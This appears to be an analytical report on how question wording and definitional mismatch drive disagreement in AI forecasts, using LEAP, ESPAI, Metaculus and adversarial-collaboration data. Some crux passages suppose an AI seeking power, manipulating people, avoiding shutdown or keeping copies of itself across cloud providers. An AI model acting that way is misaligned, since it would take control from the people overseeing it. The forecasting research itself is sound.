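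Bouchard suggested several reasons for this. Some people count an ability once AI has managed a task in a minimal sense, while others want it done well and nearly every time. Some read a list of abilities as complete, while others read it as examples of thousands more. The survey said that AI had to perform each task about as reliably as a professional and at no greater cost, but readers can still picture very different systems. They can also disagree about what AI can do today, so their answers about progress by 2030 partly depend on what they think AI could do in 2025. Murphy said that the institute had tested a version with a section on current abilities, but that longer surveys have their own problems.

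Tereick and Murphy stressed that panelists had to say which scenario would match best, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it. The options therefore covered every future, but their labels could still have influenced people. Tereick also argued that if panelists had found the slow scenario very demanding, they would have given it more than 28%. Bouchard replied that if they had given it 95%, someone could have said that they had seen through the framing. Bouchard is right, because answers to a single version can't show how much its wording mattered. Finding out would require giving some panelists a scenario in which AI hardly improves.

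The outside evidence is mixed. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard cited Metaculus users, who expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst, who expected one in about 2035. The slow scenario requires less, since its robots are slower than people and sometimes need help. The software jobs now look like a low bar, since Redwood Research reported in 2026 that AI could often complete massive programming tasks if the results were easy to check. Any anchoring would be answer instability, because panelists could understand the question perfectly and still change their answers with its labels. Mathers's mistake, by contrast, was a question mismatch.

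### Cruxes that failed because of their wording

Careful forecasters can also have trouble with a question's terms. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups thought instrumental convergence was important to the risk from AI. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the idea into a crux, asking whether at least four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, would show AI models independently developing instrumental subgoals by 2030. But this crux had no value to the median member of either group. The median concerned participant gave it a 65% chance of resolving yes, but put the chance of existential catastrophe at 21% whatever the answer.

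The participants' comments suggest that the wording was the problem. Ume, who was concerned, thought such examples would mean little because they would be easy to produce. Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. Wesley, also concerned, asked who would judge what counted as a demonstration, and called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so heavily on the answer. A second attempt, which also scored zero, was a question about whether 40% of a panel of evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists and other experts would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek resources and self-preservation.

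Other versions of the idea did better. One question was whether developers would try to disable an AI that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power. It listed behaviour that would count as seeking power, such as taking control of a bank account or manipulating people. This was among the skeptics' five best cruxes. The best convergent crux, METR's tests for replication and avoiding shutdown, drew on the same idea. Even with that crux, James, a skeptic, worried that an AI might meet the conditions in a "Yes, but only barely" form, and Wesley said that his answer varied "massively" with what would count as resisting shutdown. The judges might accept a system that keeps spare copies of itself with several cloud providers, or they might require one that can break into secure computing centres.

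Thresholds caused similar trouble. A question about whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no value to the median participant in either group, partly because the country had grown about that fast in earlier booms. A question about whether world growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2070 was worth 8.9% of an oracle to the median concerned participant, more than any crux that resolves by 2030. The second question's later deadline and the extra time participants spent on it also contributed to the difference. A reader who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the concerned group considered economic growth irrelevant.

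Some questions failed as cruxes because one side didn't trust the judges. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2% if experts chosen by that group agreed that someone had solved alignment in principle, while the skeptics' median wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a question makes a poor crux when its answer depends on people who clearly belong to one side. Both groups may understand the wording of such a question, but one is forecasting what the other side's experts will say.

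Even "powerful AI" by 2100, on which the groups nearly agreed, would count as having arrived only once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that AI had met the definition. A forecaster answering the question as written would have to allow for economists who are slow to notice or hard to persuade. Both groups' medians were close to 90%, which leaves little room for this and suggests either that participants trusted the economists or that they were mostly thinking about the AI rather than the panel's verdict.

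The conditional forecasts were also ambiguous. Participants estimated the probability of catastrophe if a crux came true, and they could consider either the effect of that event alone or everything they would infer from it. New safety rules might reduce the risk, for example, but governments might also pass them only because AI had become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues judged from participants' explanations that most had used the wider reading. Xander, for instance, would have lowered his forecast after a year of 15% growth because it would mean that humanity had survived a year with very advanced AI. A participant who considered only the effect of growth might have raised theirs without disagreeing with Xander about AI.

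The study's finding that events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement therefore applies to the questions as the organisers wrote them. Better wording might have made questions about some of the same ideas more informative, but they would have had to be much more informative to explain most of the disagreement.

### The title and the tests on Metaculus

The title of Metaculus's "general AI" question suggests a broad idea, but the resolution criteria require a single system to pass four tests, one of which involves a robot assembling a model car. Users who skip the criteria, or expect moderators to interpret them generously, may be forecasting a different event from users who apply them as written.

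The forecasts for "weakly general AI" suggest that many users follow the criteria. The forecast date stayed at 2028 from 2022 to 2026, although AI improved greatly. If users had been forecasting a loose idea of weakly general AI, the date should have moved earlier, and many would probably have said that it had already arrived. The stable date makes more sense if they were waiting for one system to pass every listed test. But the date could also have stayed the same because early forecasts were optimistic and later progress only justified them.

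The date for "general AI" is harder to interpret. The forecast had reached July 2033 by February 2026, about a year after the mid-2032 date that Bouchard cites for a household robot. Users could have arrived at that date by taking the model car requirement seriously and expecting robotics to be the last obstacle, or by ignoring the requirement and expecting AGI, in a general sense, in the early 2030s.

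Even the part about the car can be read by its letter or its spirit. Rosenberg and colleagues borrowed it from Metaculus as a crux for 2030. It requires a system with "general robotic capabilities", of the kind that could assemble the car from ordinary instructions, but a single demonstration counts as proof. A reader who concentrates on "general" will imagine a versatile robot, while one who concentrates on the demonstration will look for only one success. The median forecast was 20% among the concerned and 5% among the skeptics, yet Flint, a skeptic, gave it 75%. Flint may have been more optimistic about robots than nearly everyone else, or may have had the single demonstration in mind.

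A disputed resolution would be the best evidence, because users who had forecast the spirit of a question would object when moderators applied its exact wording. Neither AGI question had resolved by February 2026, so moderators had not yet had to choose between the two readings. Until they do, Metaculus could learn more by asking some users for the date with the model car test included and others for the date without it. If the answers were the same, users would either be ignoring that test or expecting another one to take longer. A separate forecast for each test would show which.

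## Estimating the share due to question mismatch

No study appears to have directly measured how much of the disagreement among AI forecasters comes from question mismatch. The share also depends on which forecasters we mean. People who make public statements about AGI choose their own definitions, while survey respondents answer one of a few printed questions. The skeptics and the concerned worked on a single question for two months and still disagreed widely. Mismatch could account for much more of the disagreement in public statements than in a study like that, so a single figure for all these groups would mean little.

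### Arguments on a podcast

The closest study to a direct measurement, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), examines arguments rather than forecasts. It used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each guest's reasoning into premises, paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and judged whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, they looked for the premises on which the two arguments conflicted. They classified each conflict as one over current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values, and set aside any that would disappear once another was settled.

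| Topic | Opposed pairs | Pairs that truly conflict | Share of root conflicts that are about definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82% | 4% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 37% | 0.2% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 26% | 10% |

On existential risk, 40% of the root conflicts were about causes and 26% were about forecasts. If these results are taken at face value, question mismatch is a small part of that dispute. It could be a larger part of the debate about jobs, where nearly two thirds of the opposed pairs were compatible. For example, an optimist who expects AI to create new jobs and a pessimist who expects it to widen inequality may both be right.

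Compatible conclusions don't always indicate mismatch, because the two speakers may have discussed different subjects. The 4% could also be too low. In one of the pairs that Koçak and colleagues describe, Yann LeCun argues that gradual development will keep catastrophic risks manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control superintelligence in the long run. The models traced this disagreement mainly to different forecasts and beliefs about causes. But Yampolskiy's argument is about keeping software free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and LeCun doesn't give a time frame for his conclusion. If LeCun had only the next few decades in mind, part of the conflict comes from considering different periods. Speakers also left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them.

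### Splitting the variance

Forecasts are numbers, so we can divide their spread more exactly. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a fraction p of respondents get one wording of a question and the rest get another. Suppose also that the average answers to the two wordings differ by d, and that the answers to each wording have a standard deviation of s.

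The mean of all the answers lies between the two groups' means, at a distance of (1 − p)d from the first and pd from the second. Averaging the squares of these distances over all respondents gives p(1 − p)d², which is the variance due to wording. The variance within each group is s², so

share due to wording = p(1 − p)d² / (p(1 − p)d² + s²)

For dates, it makes sense to use the logarithm of the waiting time, so that five and ten years are as far apart as 50 and 100, and a few very distant dates don't dominate the variance. In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years and of FAOL within 93, so d is ln(93 / 24), or 1.35. With equal groups, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the variance due to wording is 0.46.

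The share then depends on s, which measures how much people disagree when they answer the same question. If s is 1, about two thirds of answers lie within a factor of 2.7 of the middle, and wording explains 0.46 / 1.46, or 31%, of the variance. If s is 1.5, about two thirds lie within a factor of 4.5, and the share falls to 17%.

The formula requires the average of individual answers, but the 24 and 93 years come from averaged probability curves, which can give a very different result. If three people give waits of 10, 20 and 1,000 years, the median is 20 years, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to 58 years.

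### The spread in the survey's own data

AI Impacts has published anonymised answers from the survey, and Adamczewski summarised them, so we don't have to guess s. The figures below come from respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance.

| Years until a 50% chance | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |

In both rows, the median is roughly midway between the 15th and 85th percentiles on a logarithmic scale, so a bell curve in log years is a reasonable approximation. Those percentiles are 2.07 standard deviations apart on a bell curve, so s is ln(50 / 7) / 2.07, or 0.95, for HLMI and 1.11 for FAOL. The medians give a d of 1.25. If the two groups were the same size, wording would explain about 27% of the variance. More people answered the HLMI question than the FAOL one, and using the actual proportions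 lowers the figure to 25%.

The share is only 27%, even though typical answers to the two questions differ by a factor of 3.5, because two randomly chosen respondents have an even chance of having answered the same question. In that case, the choice of question can't explain any of their disagreement. If one answered about HLMI and the other about FAOL, it explains 42% of the expected squared difference between them.

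The estimate also depends on technical choices. The percentiles leave out the most extreme answers. Including three answers of "never" for FAOL, counted as 100 million years each, would reduce the share from 27% to about 20%. Using probabilities instead of dates reduces it further, with wording explaining roughly 15% of the variance in the estimated chance of arrival within 20 years.

By any of these measures, most of the spread is between people who answered the same question. They don't seem to realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

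### What the 27% includes

The 27% is an upper limit on the share due to mismatch between the two questions, because it also includes any answer instability the questions caused. The survey data can't separate that instability from mismatch.

Changing the answer format clearly doesn't change the event being forecast, but it can still explain a fair amount of variance. People who gave probabilities put HLMI twice as far away as people who gave years, so d is ln 2, or 0.69. If both formats produced the same spread of answers, format explains about 12% of the variance in HLMI dates, none of which is question mismatch. If format had the same effect on FAOL, format and wording together would explain about a third of the variance in the whole survey.

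People who read the same words can also understand them differently, and the formula includes this mismatch in s². Grace and colleagues found that 196 of the 2,778 respondents, or 7%, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, although the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. In a few cases the probabilities added up to 100%, which suggests that these people were giving the chance of arrival in each separate period. Others wrote a calendar year instead of a number of years. The researchers removed or corrected such answers, but they couldn't do the same for someone who took "every task" to mean "nearly every task", because that person's answers would look normal.

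The 27% is therefore not a strict limit on all the mismatch in the survey, but unnoticed misreadings would have to be common and large to add much. If a fifth of the people who answered one question had a different event in mind, and expected it to take half or twice as long as the intended one, this would add only 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.69², or 0.08, to a variance of about 1.

### Bias, information and noise

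The remaining variance isn't all belief difference either. Some of it comes from people who would give another answer if asked again next week. Satopää and colleagues published a model in 2021 that helps to separate such fluctuations from real knowledge. They assume that every event has a hidden score, T, and happens if the score is above zero. A forecaster's probability reflects an imperfect impression of that score, Z. The model describes the impression with three quantities:

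- Bias = E[Z] − E[T], the amount by which the forecaster's impressions are too high or too low on average.
- Information = cov(Z, T), how closely the impressions follow the true scores.
- Noise = var(Z) − cov(Z, T), the variation that has nothing to do with the true scores.

If a forecaster's impressions have a variance of 0.7 and a covariance of 0.4 with the truth, 0.4 of the variance is information and the remaining 0.3 is noise. By comparison, *Partial Information Framework* (2015) divides a forecaster's error into only bias and noise. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) gives noise as var(Z) − var(T), but that would be negative for someone who gave every event the same probability.

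Noise should be distinguished from other disagreement because two people can disagree for good reasons. If one has studied computer chips and the other labour markets, their forecasts should differ, and the difference contains information, whereas noise is worth removing. Averaging many forecasts reduces noise but leaves any shared bias, so noise affects the spread between individuals much more than the gap between two large groups.

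The model has no separate term for question mismatch. A forecaster who always imagines an easier event than the question describes would seem biased, and one who occasionally misreads a question would seem noisy. Researchers also can't estimate any of the three quantities until they know what happened, so they could apply the model to the XPT questions that have resolved, but not to those about HLMI or extinction.

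Even with outcomes, one answer per person can't show whether an unusual forecast is a settled view or a passing fluctuation. Asking the same people the same question again can. If the fluctuations on the two occasions are unrelated, the covariance between people's first and second answers measures how much their settled views differ, and the rest of the variance is fluctuation. The variance of HLMI dates among people who named years is about 0.9. If their answers a month apart had a correlation of 0.7, settled differences would account for 0.63 of it and fluctuation for 0.27. (ESPAI respondents answered only once, so the 0.7 is invented.)

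It is easy to ask a language model the same question repeatedly. People are harder to test this way, because after a day they remember their answer and after a year they may have good reason to change it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the model of bias, information and noise to language models trained under different scoring rules, pooling five runs of each. Training with the Brier score, which penalises squared errors, helped mostly by adding information, while training with a logarithmic score did comparatively more to reduce noise.

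Some people have answered the same question more than once. In the adversarial collaboration, participants restated their probability of extinction for each crux, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, the same person's figure sometimes changed from one crux to the next. Some of these changes may be noise, but others came from what participants had learned. The data file's description lists no date column, which would make it hard to separate the two.

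### Why public forecasts could differ more

The survey's 27% is no limit at all for public debate, where forecasters use many more than two definitions.

In February 2026, Metaculus users put weakly general AI about two years away and general AI about seven. Suppose a third of public forecasters mean the first event, a third mean the second, and a third mean something much harder, such as a transformed economy, which a typical person would put 25 years away. These different definitions then produce a variance of 1.06 in log years. If forecasts of any one event also have a standard deviation (s) of 1 in log years, definitions explain 52% of the total variance. If s is 1.5, they explain 32%.

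Small differences between definitions also matter more as the events get closer. Suppose someone expects an easier kind of AGI in 2028 and a harder kind in 2032. In 2016, the harder kind was about 1.3 times as far away as the easier kind (16 years versus 12), but by 2026 it was three times as far away (six years versus two). Mismatch may therefore explain a growing share of the disagreement among people who expect AGI soon, even if their definitions haven't changed.

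Published medians can exaggerate the role of wording. Grace and colleagues compare their two survey dates, 2047 and 2116, with 2039 from Metaculus in 2023, 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, 2040 from Cotra and 2060 from Holden Karnofsky. If we count the years from when each forecast appeared, removing 2116, the date for FAOL, reduces the variance in log years by nearly three quarters. But each survey date combines the forecasts of hundreds of people, which hides most of their disagreement. Forecasts from formal models differ even more, with medians from 2052 to after 3000, and Grace and colleagues think methods and assumptions may help explain why the models' results differ from people's judgments.

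The two forecasters from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland, both dated Automated Coder and TED-AI. Measured from April 2026, Kokotajlo's medians were 2.2 years away for Automated Coder and 3.2 for TED-AI, and Lifland's were 4.2 and about 7.2. The difference between milestones explains 28% of the variance in log years, and the difference between forecasters explains almost all the rest. The milestone's share would probably be higher among people whose definitions are less similar.

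People can share a definition and still disagree widely. Field asked people who all had the same definition of AGI whether it was too far away to be worth worrying about. Their answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.31, compared with 1.41 if they had been spread evenly over all five points. Some of this disagreement may be about what is worth worrying about rather than when AGI will arrive.

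In public debate, people also choose their definitions, so there may be no single correct share. Suppose Anna expects an easy milestone in two years and a hard one in six, while Ben expects them in six and 18. If Anna talks about the easy one and Ben the hard one, their forecasts differ by a factor of nine, and the definitions account for half of that gap on a log scale. If they swap milestones, both say "six years" and seem to agree, but with a shared definition their forecasts would differ by a factor of three. LEAP and the AI Futures Project are closer to the second case, since the group with the more demanding definition gives the earlier date.

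### Extinction by 2100

The same method gives a very different result for ESPAI's extinction questions. The choice between the three wordings explains only about half of one per cent of the variance in whether someone gave a probability of at least 10%. Some of the remaining variance may still come from respondents understanding the same wording in different ways.

The variance formula is less useful for the skeptics and the concerned, because everyone answered one question and the organisers chose participants who disagreed. We can instead calculate how much a misunderstanding would have to change their answers to explain the gap. The final medians, 0.12% and 20%, are 2.3 apart in base-ten log-odds. Clearing up a misunderstanding that doubled the skeptics' figure to about 0.25% would close 14% of that gap. To close half of it, their figure would have to rise to 1.7%, about 14 times what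 they gave after two months of work. Few skeptics are likely to have misread the question that badly.

Public statements about "AI risk" leave much more room for mismatch because they often give no date. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

### Three estimates

The ranges below are this report's own estimates based on these calculations, not published findings. The confidence level is the estimated chance that a well-designed study would find a share within the range.

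| Disagreement | Measure | Share due to question mismatch | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AGI timelines | Variance in log years | 25–60% | Low (55%) |
| Expert-survey timelines, with HLMI and FAOL combined | Variance in log years | 10–30% | Moderate (65%) |
| Extinction by 2100, between groups given the same definition | Log-odds gap | 0–15% | Fairly high (80%) |

Forecasters' answers also vary with how a question is asked, so the disagreement that question mismatch doesn't explain isn't necessarily about beliefs. This instability probably explains at least a tenth of the variance in the survey timelines, judging by how much answers change when the survey asks for probabilities instead of years.

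The range for public timelines is wide mainly because nobody knows how often forecasters use each definition. A study could collect a large sample of public forecasts, record the event each forecaster had in mind, and also ask them all to date one common event. If the variance in log years were more than 60% lower for the common event, the estimate here would be too low. If the variance were about the same, or higher because people who expect fast progress tend to choose harder milestones, the estimate would be too high. The result would also depend on the sample, since the dates given by company heads who all expect AGI within five years vary less than those from a group that includes people who expect it next century.

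For expert surveys, the most useful evidence would explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. If most respondents said on reflection that the two were different events, and still gave them different dates, the share due to mismatch would be near the top of the range. If the gap mostly disappeared when respondents weren't asked about particular jobs first, the share would fall to 10% or less. The share would also be lower, probably under 10%, in a survey that asked only about HLMI, because the only remaining mismatch would come from people reading the same question differently.

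The estimate for extinction would rise if participants had counted different events. To check this, they could say, for example, whether a nuclear war that began after AI upset the balance of power would count as a catastrophe caused by AI, and then revise their forecasts using an agreed answer. If the skeptics' median rose to 0.5% and the concerned group's stayed at 20%, mismatch would account for 27% of the gap, well above the range. If neither median changed, the share would be close to zero.

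## Designing questions that reduce the mismatch

Public forecasters could probably narrow the spread in their AGI dates substantially by agreeing on one event to forecast. Survey designers have less to gain, because their respondents already answer the same written question, but they can test the wording before the survey begins. The technique that helps depends on what is wrong with the question.

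### Unclear events

Decision analysts check questions with the clairvoyant test. A question passes if a clairvoyant, someone who knows everything about the future, could answer it without asking what any of the words mean. "Will there be AGI by 2030?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which abilities count and whether "by 2030" includes that year. ESPAI's instruction to assume no major disruption to science also fails, because the clairvoyant might foresee a war that cuts research spending by a tenth and not know whether that counts as major.

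The test helps writers find awkward cases in advance. In their survey of economists, Karger and colleagues asked about a household robot that could do at least four of five named chores in more than 99% of attempts. A clairvoyant who foresaw one robot that cooks and another that does laundry could not have answered, so the researchers specified that a single robot had to do the chores. They also covered cases in which a question might stop making sense. For example, they told participants who thought human economic activity might end to enter GDP growth of −100%.

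However, writers can only test a question against futures they think of, and they already know what they meant. Murphy and colleagues report that forecasters interpreted LEAP's question about students' use of AI in opposing ways, and note that such confusion can remain after "extensive vetting".

Pretesting shows how a question is understood by people who don't know what its writer meant. Before running ESPAI, AI Impacts had test respondents take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they were working out their answers. The researchers could then hear misreadings that they couldn't have detected from a numerical answer, and these tests led them to suspect the confusion over physical work.

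Surveys don't always reword a question after finding that people misread it. AI Impacts has kept nearly all its wording the same since 2016 so that it can compare years, and the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) has persisted. A survey can improve its wording and still compare years by giving the old wording to a random part of the sample and the new wording to everyone else. The difference between the two groups' answers estimates the effect of the new wording, which can then be accounted for when comparing new results with old ones.

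There seems to be no experiment comparing pretested and untested questions about AI. ESPAI's 2023 questions were pretested, yet 7% of respondents gave lower probabilities for later dates than for earlier ones. The share might have been higher without pretesting.

Researchers can also ask every respondent to restate the question. In a large survey, a multiple-choice check is easier to process than free text. LEAP could have asked panelists whether they were estimating the chance of rapid progress or the percentage of the panel that would choose "rapid". David Mathers, the superforecaster who confused two versions of the question, would probably have noticed his mistake. Anyone who fails the check should get an explanation and another try, because excluding them would leave a sample of unusually careful readers. This technique, too, seems untested on AI forecasts.

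### Proxies that miss the point

A clear question can still measure the wrong thing. One LEAP question asks what share of scientific papers will be "AI-engaged" in 2030, meaning that their abstracts contain a keyword from a list. The study behind this measure includes critical engagement with AI, so a paper on why doctors should not trust AI diagnoses could count. Another question uses a series on private investment in AI that probably leaves out what publicly traded companies spend on their own research and data centres. Someone could forecast both numbers correctly and still be wrong about how much scientists rely on AI or how much companies spend on it.

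Researchers accept such proxies because the questions people care about most are often the hardest to settle, and researchers need answers they can check, both to reward accuracy and to learn whose forecasts deserve trust. The best solution is to ask both the question people care about and a proxy that can be checked. For example, titotal proposes first asking panelists for their own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panelists would then give the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and estimate what share of the panel would agree with them if they judged progress to be rapid. Researchers could score the second and third answers.

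Together, the answers would separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. For other proxies, researchers can ask forecasters how much a given result would change their answer to the direct question, as the adversarial collaboration did with its cruxes.

It is unclear whether people answer unscored questions as carefully as scored ones. The survey after the XPT did not reward accuracy and produced some contradictory answers about economic growth, but it also differed from the tournament in other ways.

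A scored question also needs a way of deciding the result. LEAP has used several.

| LEAP question | How the institute will settle it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Epoch AI's published results, or at least three outside experts if there are none | Scores may stop being informative |
| Whether AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | The Clay Mathematics Institute reports a solution; if people solved it with AI's help, five mathematicians judge how much AI contributed | The verdict depends partly on when the institute reports |
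| When AGI will exist | Most of the panel agrees that a system meets a written definition | Forecasters must also predict the panel |
| Which progress scenario fits best | The share of the panel choosing each one | The same, and "best" has no exact meaning |

Fixed criteria let everyone check the result, but the data can change. LEAP asked panelists to forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist, and gave 2% as the existing level. A later version of the source implied about 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 was therefore nine times the original level but only 4.4 times the revised one. A panelist who had made their forecast by multiplying the existing level would have wanted to change their answer.

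An expert panel can handle revised data and unforeseen cases, but forecasters must then predict the panel's judgment as well as AI progress. Someone who expects AI to meet LEAP's definition of AGI in 2040, and most of the panel to take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. So should someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2045 and the panel to agree at once. Asking when AI will meet the definition and when the panel will accept it would distinguish the two forecasts. The panel's membership may also change. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and the rules let the institute recruit a similar panel if necessary.

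The Forecasting Research Institute is still experimenting with ways to score forecasts that have no independent answer, and there is no good evidence yet that either method produces better forecasts. A sensible compromise is to use public data for anything countable and a panel only for what needs judgement. The survey should print the exact question the panel will answer.

### Hidden differences in definition

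Two people in conversation can stop using the word "AGI" and check what they still disagree about. A survey can't do this with each respondent, but it can ask them all when they expect each of several milestones. These might be AI that can do 90% of remote work, AI that can do all remote work, AI that can do all physical work too, and AI that actually does most of the world's work. A long gap before the third milestone shows that the respondent thinks capable robots are hard to build, and a long gap before the fourth shows that they expect slow adoption. Two people who both said "AGI in 2035" may find that they meant different milestones.

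The milestone ladders that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt have published show that one person's dates can differ by years depending on the milestone. Nobody seems to have tested whether filling in a ladder reduces disagreement between people. Seeing several milestones together may also encourage people to spread out their dates, so some respondents should see only one.

A bridging question is about the interval between two milestones, for example "If machines can do every task, how long will it be until they can do every occupation?" The answer shows whether a forecaster regards the two as the same event ("no time at all") or as separate events ("fifty years").

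Respondents should date the second milestone as well as estimate the interval, because adding the median interval to the median date of the first milestone can give the wrong median for the second. Suppose a forecaster thinks that machines are equally likely to master every task in 10, 20 or 60 years, and that every occupation will then take another 0, 5 or 40 years, again with equal chances. The medians are 20 and 5 years, which add up to 25, but the median of the nine possible combinations is 50 years. No survey of AI researchers appears to have used this bridging question.

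Conditional questions address differences in what forecasters assume by stating the assumption. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely the pace of AI progress would be to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. People who disagree about when AI will reach that level can still give the same answer. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly asked for many of its risk forecasts under specified scenarios for AI progress, to estimate how much risk rapid progress would add.

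The economists' survey is the best evidence that this technique can locate a disagreement. To keep people from reading the condition differently, the question could begin "Suppose you learn that this has happened, and take into account whatever else that would tell you about the world."

### Unstable answers

Randomly assigning people to different wordings and formats shows how much their answers depend on the question's form, though it doesn't make the answers more stable. It allowed AI Impacts to discover that the predicted wait for HLMI differs by a factor of two depending on whether respondents name years or probabilities. AI Impacts has kept using every version in later surveys, but readers can misunderstand the results. Some people thought that only a few respondents had answered ESPAI's extinction questions, when nearly everyone had answered one of three versions.

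Consistency checks go further by giving people a chance to correct their answers. In the economists' survey, someone who expected growth of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios couldn't consistently expect 4% overall, because one of the three had to happen. Karger and colleagues emailed economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers seemed inconsistent or implausible, explained the problem, and invited them to revise, stressing that this was optional.

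After this, 13 of the 159 people in those groups (8%) still had a growth forecast outside the range of their own scenarios, and the researchers excluded those forecasts. Among the 401 members of the public, who received no emails, 140 (35%) had such a forecast. The public may have made more mistakes initially, so the emails may not explain the whole difference. The revisions and exclusions changed the group medians only slightly. For example, economists' median forecast for the late 2020s under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. Checks like these probably improve individual forecasts more than they change a group's apparent view.

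A similar check could catch contradictions between answers to ESPAI's two question formats. If someone gives 2043 as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, and then gives it a 35% chance of arriving by 2046, the survey could show both answers and ask which one to keep.

Asking the same people again can reveal how much their answers change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists twice, about nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. The scale ranks credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 of a level, but 15% of repeat participants moved up more than one level and 11% moved down more than one. Shared news about AI should have pushed most people in the same direction, so the large moves down suggest that some answers are unstable. Some people may also have had good reasons to change their minds,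 and asking a random part of the panel again after a few weeks would leave less time for that.

### The HLMI and FAOL questions rewritten

The following version makes the difference between tasks and occupations explicit and has each respondent date both.

> When could machines do all the work that people do? Please forecast what machines will be able to do, even if nobody uses them to do it. If machines could drive every lorry but companies still hired drivers, lorry driving would count. "The list" means the 2025 edition of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, including physical work. Machines can do something on the list if they can do it without human help, better than an experienced worker and at a lower cost. Ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service. Assume that world spending on research, after inflation, never falls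 more than a quarter below its 2025 level. Machines reach milestone A when they can do every task on the list, given each task separately. They reach milestone B when they can do every occupation on the list for a year, including deciding what needs doing and correcting mistakes. (1) By the end of which year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines will have reached milestone A? Write "never" if you think the chance will never get that high. (2) Answer the same question for milestone B. (3) Suppose machines have just reached milestone A. How many more years will it take for milestone B to have a 50% chance? Write 0 if reaching A would mean that they had already reached B. (4) Which task and which occupation do you think machines will master last? You may now change any of your answers.

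Both milestones now have the same assumption, which originally applied only to HLMI, and a figure replaces the vague phrase "major disruption". They also use the same list of jobs, so "every" has a definite meaning and physical work clearly counts. The list is American and will become dated, but these drawbacks are minor compared with the benefit of knowing that everyone means the same jobs. The lorry example addresses the confusion between ability and adoption.

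The remaining difference is whether machines can combine separate tasks into a whole job. If respondents still put the milestones decades apart and give a long interval in question 3, they probably see them as two separate events. If they answer 0 there but gave the milestones different dates, their answers are unstable, and the survey should flag the contradiction.

Everyone now considers the hardest cases, but only after giving their first answers, so any revisions show how much those cases matter.

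Half the sample should see milestone B first, and half should give probabilities for fixed dates, using the same dates for both milestones. Some respondents should see only one milestone, because people who see both may adjust their answers to look consistent. Identifying which feature of the old questions caused the gap would still require the factorial experiment. The new wording is untested and would need a think-aloud trial first.

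### The LEAP scenario question rewritten

This version keeps some of the original's abilities but is much shorter.

> What will AI be able to do by the end of 2030?
>
> An ability counts if AI can do the work as reliably as professionals did in 2025, and for no more than their pay. It doesn't matter how many people use it. AI has reached a level if it can do at least two of the three things listed under that level.
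>
> **Level 1**
> - Complete half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.
> - Review the research on almost any topic as well as a capable doctoral student.
> - Write short stories of respectable quality.
>
> **Level 2**
> - Complete nearly all freelance software jobs that take up to five days.
> - Make rapid advances in fields such as solar power, with people assisting.
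> - Write novels that a publisher would release after ordinary editing.
>
> **Level 3**
> - Outperform every freelance software engineer.
> - Finish years of research in months or less.
> - Write novels good enough to win a major prize.
>
> 1. What is the highest level that AI will have reached by December 31, 2030? What probability do you give to each of "none", level 1, level 2 and level 3? The four should add up to 100%.
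>
> 2. In January 2031, we will ask at least 100 AI experts which level AI had reached by that date. What is the probability that each of the four answers will be the most common?
>
> 3. If you thought AI had reached level 3, what percentage of the experts would you expect to agree with you?

The first question asks what the report's readers wanted to know, and the second gives the institute an answer it can score. Respondents who see both are less likely to mistake one for the other, and the third question helps explain any difference between the answers. Each question comes after the descriptions, so respondents don't have to remember it while they read.

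The numbered levels replace "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", which may have influenced people's idea of normal progress. "None" is an option for forecasters like Bouchard who found even the slow scenario too ambitious. The two-out-of-three rule replaces "best matching", so that experts who agree about AI's abilities should also agree about its level. The question no longer covers robots, which need a separate question with its own levels because AI might advance quickly in mental work and slowly in physical work.

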